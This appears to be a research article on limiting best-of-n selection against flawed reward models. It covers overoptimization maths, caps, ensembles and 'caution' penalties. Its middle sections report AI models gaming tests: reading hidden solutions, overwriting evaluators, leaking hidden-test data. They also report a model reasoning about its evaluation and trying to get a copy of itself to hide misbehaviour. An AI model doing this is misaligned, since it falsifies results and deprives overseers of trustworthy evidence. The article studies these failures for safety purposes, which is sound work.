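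Real training can fall well short of nᵏ. The simplest way to distil best-of-n is to fine-tune the model on the winning answers, but Gui and colleagues found that this gave only a marginal improvement, and Amini and colleagues also got poor results. Imperfect training can also make the new model produce some outputs more than nᵏ times as often as the original did.

In expert iteration, a search improves on a policy and the policy then learns to imitate the search. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, using tree search. Repeating this process made AlphaZero stronger because the results of finished games kept correcting its estimates. A fixed reward model provides no such correction, so Gao and colleagues recommend training a new one on fresh human feedback between rounds.

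Distillation can also pass on a rare exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers distilled six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Within 100 further steps of reinforcement learning, two of the models began to hack, and their true reward collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all. Filtering the solutions by true reward instead of proxy reward removed the inherited hacking.

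### When the base policy already exploits the proxy

If 30% of a model's answers are exploits and these always score highest, best-of-4 returns an exploit whenever it draws one, which happens 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other base rates.

| Exploits under the base policy | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
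| 30% | 76% | 99.7% | Nearly 100% |

The limit on harm from the comparison with quantilizers still holds, but it is uninformative when the base rate of exploits is 30%, because the limit on how often best-of-4 returns an exploit is then 120%.

Exploits can become more common without outscoring honest work, as with the robot that opened both the right and the wrong drawers more often. If 30% of a model's programs solve the problem and another 30% pass the tests by cheating, best-of-4 raises each rate to about 49%.

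Reinforcement learning against a flawed verifier can push the base rate of exploits much higher than 30%. In one experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, the verifier was a language model that tended to approve anything that began like reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Even with a cap of one, which means no selection at all, such a policy produces an exploit 94% of the time.

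A synthesis of 58 studies concludes that a verifier's error rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When researchers made a verifier accept any answer with a "python" trigger, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, but the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical.

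#### How often do current models cheat?

The best recent evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run programs over many steps. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

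METR didn't publish the rate, but it did show how much the cheating affected its estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement.

Scale AI researchers reviewed agents' passing attempts at SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, for evidence of deliberate cheating. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*.

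| Model | Passed tasks examined | Share with confirmed cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A developer can't put these percentages into the best-of-n formula because they are shares of tasks the model passed. A task counts if any passing attempt cheated, so the rate per attempt could be lower. The rates also depend on what the agents could access. Much of the cheating involved finding the reference solution in the project's version history. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 13% of passed tasks, compared with 68% on the earlier one.

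The low rates for the newest models are encouraging, and Fable 5.1's rate didn't drop just because it passed fewer tasks. Fable 5 had cheated on two-thirds of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. But the set-ups weren't identical, and Luo, Luu and colleagues call their comparisons descriptive. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, had earlier found that reward hacking was declining across Anthropic's reasoning models, but it couldn't rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks.

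Other measurements of reward hacking vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that use tools, found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a Secure AI Now newsletter article, reports METR's finding that 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes METR as finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode test.

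There is some evidence that reinforcement learning itself is partly responsible. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is DeepSeek-V3 with further reinforcement learning, and V3's exploit rate on the same benchmark was 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls this comparison only suggestive because it covers one model family on one set of tasks.

### Search inside a single answer

A cap on the number of samples does not limit the search a model does while producing each one. Suppose a reasoning model considers ten approaches before it answers and submits the one it predicts will score highest. If one approach in a hundred is an exploit that always looks best, a single answer is an exploit 9.6% of the time. Best-of-4 then selects from 40 approaches and returns an exploit 33% of the time, compared with 4% if the model considered only one approach per answer. The harm limit holds in both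 cases, but in the first it is relative to a base policy that already searches.

Researchers have deliberately built this kind of search into a model. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes training a language model on search trees converted to text, so that it writes out a tree of possible moves before choosing one. The prompt sets the depth, from one to three moves, and the breadth, from two to five options. A full tree at the largest settings contains 155 positions but would count as one sample under a cap on candidates. A developer can at least see the search in this system and use the prompt to reduce it.

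A network may also search internally, without writing the search out as text. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports signs that the network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero looks ahead to future moves internally. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers decoded what looked like plans from the internal state of an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The agent had no separate planning program, and the researchers describe the evidence as suggestive of internal search. A follow-up on chess networks, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), did not establish whether the behaviour was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

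None of these board-game systems was exploiting a flawed score. Internal search causes overoptimization only if the model selects for what the verifier rewards instead of what people want. One result that Gupta and Joshi cite suggests that models can do this. On logic puzzles with a checker that models could fool, they used shortcuts more often when they put more effort into reasoning.

### A policy that works on the verifier

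The laws that Gao and colleagues fitted may not hold for a policy that deliberately manipulates the proxy. The researchers suggest that such manipulation could cause phase changes, which are sudden departures from the earlier trend. If that happened, a developer who measured the best n on a weaker model would have no reason to trust that value for a stronger one.

Manipulation can also remove the independence that a cap on attempts relies on. Suppose a hidden test has ten yes-or-no answers and a model has to guess them all. Each attempt gets all ten right one time in 1,024, so at least one of four independent attempts succeeds about 0.4% of the time. If the model can make its first attempt reveal which answers were wrong, its second attempt always succeeds. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol pack exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

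Hacking doesn't always increase steadily with training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the policy could overwrite its own evaluator. Its early attempts failed and became less frequent, but later attempts succeeded, and one model ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems. Someone who checked during the decline could have concluded that the danger had passed.

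### Counting training and deployment together

Supporters of caps can reply that these arguments only count against capping a single stage. A developer who trusts some original model can set one limit on selection relative to that model and count every stage towards it. In the ideal case, the amounts of selection at each stage multiply, so a total limit of 64 allows two rounds of best-of-4 in training and best-of-4 in use (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). No output is then more than 64 times as likely as it was under the original model.

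It is hard to check whether real training stays within such a limit. The developer can compute how much likelier any given text is under the new model than under the original, but harmless changes in style would dominate the result. If the new model makes each word of a 500-word answer just 2% likelier, the whole answer becomes about 20,000 times likelier. Comparing how often the two models show a particular kind of behaviour, such as reading hidden tests, is more informative, but it works only for behaviours the developer has thought to look for.

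She also needs evidence that the original model rarely exploits the proxy. The worst-case exploit rate of best-of-64 stays below 1% only if fewer than about one in 6,400 single answers are exploits. To be 95% confident of that, she would have to examine about 19,000 answers and find no exploits. Each answer needs a check that doesn't rely on the verifier, such as a person reading how the agent reached its result.

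The check has to cover the settings where people will use the model. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants loopholes in text games, found that a model's tendency to hack in one setting doesn't predict its behaviour in another. The check also needs repeating as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi report a verifier that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted reward alongside the training reward.

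When a check finds an exploit, blocking the route the model used may not be enough. In repair tests, Luo, Luu and colleagues found that the same hidden information sometimes remained accessible by another route, so they ran and examined new attempts after each repair. No attempt reached the hidden information with the final repairs in place.

A test that finds no misbehaviour is weaker evidence when the model may know it is being tested. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured because the misbehaviour was so easy to see. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection, and testing before release couldn't establish whether it had.

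## Is a cap free, or does it cost capability?

Limiting selection during training and use can make a model's answers better or worse. If quality peaks and then falls before a developer reaches the number of candidates she would otherwise draw, a cap at the peak gives her better answers with less computation. If quality is still rising at that number, a cap lowers it. If her verifier never makes a mistake, quality never falls as candidates are added, so a cap can only make her answers worse.

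Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found cases where a cap on the number of answers sampled would have improved accuracy. They had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, write up to 512 answers to each question, used a public reward model to choose one, and checked it against the answer key. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult questions not limited to maths, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

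A cap can also save a lot of computation. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours of processor time to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. At the same rate, 150 answers per prompt would take about eight hours.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a result about the opposite extreme. Suppose a reward model puts every pair of answers in the same order as the true reward does. The highest-scoring of n answers is then also the best of them, so the expected true reward of best-of-n is:

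E[max(r(y₁), …, r(yₙ))]

Suppose the reward model equals the true reward r and picks the best of n answers, y₁ to yₙ. No other reward model can do better with the same n answers. A cap never helps in this case, because an extra draw either beats the best answer so far or leaves it in place.

The theorem requires a perfect ranking, and a nearly perfect one isn't enough. In the earlier example, the proxy put worthless exploits, which were 0.1% of answers, at the top and ranked everything else correctly. That proxy orders 99.8% of pairs correctly, yet the answer it scores highest out of a thousand is worse on average than a single random draw. Learned reward models are far less accurate. The five that Razin and colleagues trained ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs correctly when the answers came from the language model they planned to train. Proof checkers come closest to a perfect ranking, and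 for work they can check, a cap on attempts only saves computation.

A reward model that suits uncapped search may still be a bad choice for training. Razin and colleagues show that reinforcement learning is slow when the scores of likely answers barely differ, even if the answers are ranked perfectly. In their experiments, training with a perfectly accurate model whose scores were bunched together improved true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models whose scores were more spread out. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the ranking.

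### The case for a free gain

The argument that caps are free relies on how little the last part of the climb is worth. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, a developer who covers a fraction f of the distance to the peak, measured in √KL, keeps this share of the peak gain:

1 − (1 − f)²

Stopping a fifth of the way short of the peak therefore loses only 4% of the gain. The number of candidates grows very quickly with this distance, so in the earlier illustration stopping there lowers the cap from 1,400 to about 150. It also lowers the largest possible increase in any rare harm, including harms that nobody has measured, by the same factor of about nine. The lower cap makes the system cheaper to run as well, and few developers would pay for nine times the computation to get the last 4%.

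But a developer who tunes n for quality and cost will already have stopped at about that point, so the gain comes without a loss of capability only in comparison with careless search. A safety cap changes her system only if it is lower than the n she would have chosen, and capability then falls quickly as the cap is lowered. Going from 150 candidates to 12 loses 21 percentage points of the peak gain and keeps three-quarters of it. Going from 12 to 4 loses another 21 points.

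A cap may also have no harm to prevent, since harmful selection was rare in Gui and colleagues' tests and didn't show up in the pooled robot results.

### Google DeepMind's objection

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind researchers consider limits of this kind, including quantilizers and a simpler design, the *satisficer*, which takes the first action whose value exceeds a threshold. They argue that this approach restricts an agent's planning and execution uniformly, which significantly reduces performance, and conclude that "we do not expect it will be a cost-effective safety mitigation".

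The objection also applies to best-of-n, which that passage doesn't discuss. A program that resamples code until the tests pass is a satisficer, and a cap on n reduces harm in the same way as a quantilizer. All three limit good answers as well as exploits.

The judgement is a forecast, though, and the agenda presents no measurements to support it. Its researchers note that most of the limits on optimization they discuss are untested in frontier systems, and they call for experiments on the trade-off. On GSM8K, Yu, Wu and Block found the opposite of what the forecast implies: stopping earlier would have improved performance. The forecast is more convincing for agents with reliable verifiers, where extra search mostly finds better plans.

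A developer can also set n separately for each request, allowing hundreds of candidates for a maths problem that a program can check but only two or three for an irreversible payment. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety in AI agents, lists a similar practice called risk budgeting, which sets explicit limits on tool calls, cost or exposure. According to the survey, such methods typically give up some autonomy and optimality for predictability and tighter safety margins. To vary n this way, the developer also has to know in advance which requests are dangerous.

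The DeepMind researchers recommend measuring the trade-off under conditions close to real use, then improving the safer design so that it gives up less performance. Most recent research on best-of-n has instead tried to improve the selection, so that sampling more candidates no longer does harm.

### Better selection instead of fewer candidates

An early attempt was Coste and colleagues' work in 2023 on ensembles of five reward models. As well as scoring each answer by the lowest of its five scores, they tried subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

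average score − λ · variance of the scores

Suppose the five models give answer A scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and give answer B scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 4.0. B has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0, because one model badly overrates it. The penalty subtracts λ times the variance of the scores. With λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in tests, B's score drops to 0.22 while A's stays at about 1.0.

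Using the penalized average, like using the lowest score, never led to overoptimization in the best-of-n tests. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with single reward models, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, a single reward model trained on the noisy labels needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which greatly reduced quality. The ensembles needed a penalty of only 0.01.

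The method relies on at least one of the five models not overrating a bad answer. Coste and colleagues trained all five from the same pretrained model on the same data, so the models could easily all make the same mistake, which the ensemble couldn't detect.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with an ideal n can be optimal only if the base policy covers good answers well, which roughly means that it produces them often enough. Under more realistic conditions, even a perfectly chosen cap doesn't achieve the best possible guarantee. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, selects answers under a chi-squared penalty for moving away from the base policy. Extra draws bring the result closer to a fixed target, as with QAlign, and performance provably doesn't get worse as n grows.

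In practice, the penalty seems to be too strict. Block, who worked on both papers, reports with Yu and Wu that the method struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-tuned n for most combinations of language model and reward model. They attribute this to the penalty treating all unusual answers alike, including unusually good ones.

#### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block's own method, which they call *caution*, applies the penalty to each answer separately. They first have the language model answer GSM8K's training questions. They then train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of those answers. The network's prediction error is low for ordinary answers and higher for unfamiliar ones, whose scores are less trustworthy. The system returns the answer with the highest value of:

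proxy reward − λ · prediction error

The method takes about as much extra computation as scoring the answer once more, and it needs only prompts, with no new human labels. The table shows accuracy at the best n and at 512 answers. The last column is for a system that ignores the reward model's score and picks the most familiar answer.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Familiarity alone |
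|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

With caution, accuracy on GSM8K falls slightly at one point as n increases, although Yu, Wu and Block describe it as rising steadily. They also report a 15.5% improvement there (11.1 percentage points), comparing caution at its best n with ordinary best-of-n at 512 answers. Stopping ordinary best-of-n at its peak would recover 7.8 of those points, and caution would add the other 3.3.

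That comparison favors the cap, because it assumes she knows where the peak is. Caution is most useful to a developer who doesn't know this, at least on questions like those used to train the small network. On BigBench-Hard, caution still lost 7.5 points between its peak and 512 answers, so it would have needed a cap as well.

On both harder sets, the system did better without the reward model's score, which suggests the score was unreliable on those questions. Part of caution's success may come from favouring answers in the expected format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a laundry problem first out of 1,000. The solution also didn't give its final answer in the required format, and with caution it dropped to 996th.

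Caution also needs tuning. With 512 answers on GSM8K, accuracy was 72.5% at λ = 0.2 and 81.0% at λ = 0.8. A larger network that predicted the representations more accurately did worse, because it predicted unfamiliar answers well too. Yu, Wu and Block also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-n by a margin that grows with n, but their proof covers only a simplified linear model with strong assumptions.

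### What rivals gain from more search

A company that caps its search also has to consider what a competitor could achieve without a cap. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to write 200 solutions to each problem. The same model then judged each solution repeatedly, and the system returned the one with the best average verdict, using direct comparisons to settle near-ties. The table shows how many problems this system solved, alongside the number that o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, solved with one answer per problem.

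| Method | AIME 2024 maths exam (15 problems) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Most common of 200 answers | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Best-judged of 200 answers | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| o1-preview, one answer | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

With 200 attempts, an ordinary model matched or beat o1-preview, which its developers had trained specifically for such problems. The comparison is rough because each result comes from a single run and the o1-preview scores are published figures. When Zhao and colleagues ran o1-preview themselves, it scored lower than the published figures on AIME and higher on LiveBench Reasoning.

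Accuracy was still improving at 200 solutions. It rose even when Zhao and colleagues counted only problems for which at least one solution was right, which is the opposite of what overoptimization would cause. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a right solution that is also rigorous and clearly written, and so easier to recognise. The improvement took a lot of computation, because the model checked each solution 50 times in these tests, or 10,000 checks per problem at 200 solutions.

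A cap on the number of sampled solutions can keep a system from finding the correct answer. On one AIME problem, only one of 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. The system chose correctly because the model gave the correct solution an average score of 0.98, compared with 0.36 for the most common wrong answer. If each solution has a 1 in 200 chance of being right, a set of eight would include a right one only about 4% of the time, compared with 63% for a set of 200.

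These results don't measure what parallel search adds to the best models of 2026, which already search a lot within a single answer. Zhao and colleagues expect more capable models to gain more from search, because their solutions should be sounder and easier to verify. More recent tests on small models gave mixed results. Wider beam search improved accuracy in all eight combinations that Joo and Klabjan tested, while ordinary best-of-n, as tested by Yu, Wu and Block, got worse on every set of questions in the earlier table.

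Companies therefore face competitive pressure against caps mainly where verifiers are good. A company with a poor reward model has its own reasons to stop searching early, provided it measures true quality. But if customers compare products by a score with the same flaws as the proxy, a company that searches past the point where true quality peaks can look better while its answers get worse.

According to *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), there will always be pressure to put performance ahead of safety, and safe systems are unlikely to work as fast as unsafe ones. The DeepMind researchers want broad agreement on standards to prevent a race to the bottom. A common cap would remove the disadvantage of going first, but it would be hard to enforce because customers see only the answer a company returns, not how many candidates it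 drew.

### Paying to prevent rare disasters

A cap that isn't worth its price in average quality may still be worth it as protection against rare, severe harm. In the earlier case of a one-in-a-million dangerous answer that the proxy scores highest, the best cap balances the gain in ordinary quality against this expected harm:

gain(n) − n · H / 1,000,000

H is how many standard deviations worse in quality a dangerous answer is than a typical one. The table uses the same illustrative curve, which peaks at 1,400 candidates.

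| Harm of a dangerous answer (H) | Best cap | Share of the peak gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 850 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | About 74 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 3 | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0% |

With H = 100,000, the developer should give up more than half of the possible gain. With H = 1,000,000, no selection is worthwhile. Even single answers from the base policy lose one standard deviation of quality on average, so she should probably not use the model without other protection.

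These caps are best if the proxy is certain to favour dangerous answers. If it scores them no higher than other answers, a cap lowers quality without making the system safer. A developer who thinks there is a 1% chance that her proxy favours disasters can multiply H by 0.01. For disasters with H = 100,000, that raises the best cap from 3 to about 74.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes objectives that emphasize catastrophic outcomes, such as conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst few percent of results. If a developer averages only the worst 1% of answers, a one-in-a-million disaster counts a hundred times as much as in the overall average, which favours a much lower cap.

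A monitor that checks answers before the system returns them can reduce the same harm without limiting the quality of ordinary answers. If it blocks 99% of dangerous answers, the best cap for H = 100,000 is again about 74 instead of 3. The DeepMind agenda relies heavily on monitoring, which helps explain why its researchers don't consider limits on optimization cost-effective. But a monitor has to detect the danger, and it may miss the same problems as the reward model that scored the answer highly. A cap limits how often best-of-n returns dangerous answers even if no one knows what they look like.
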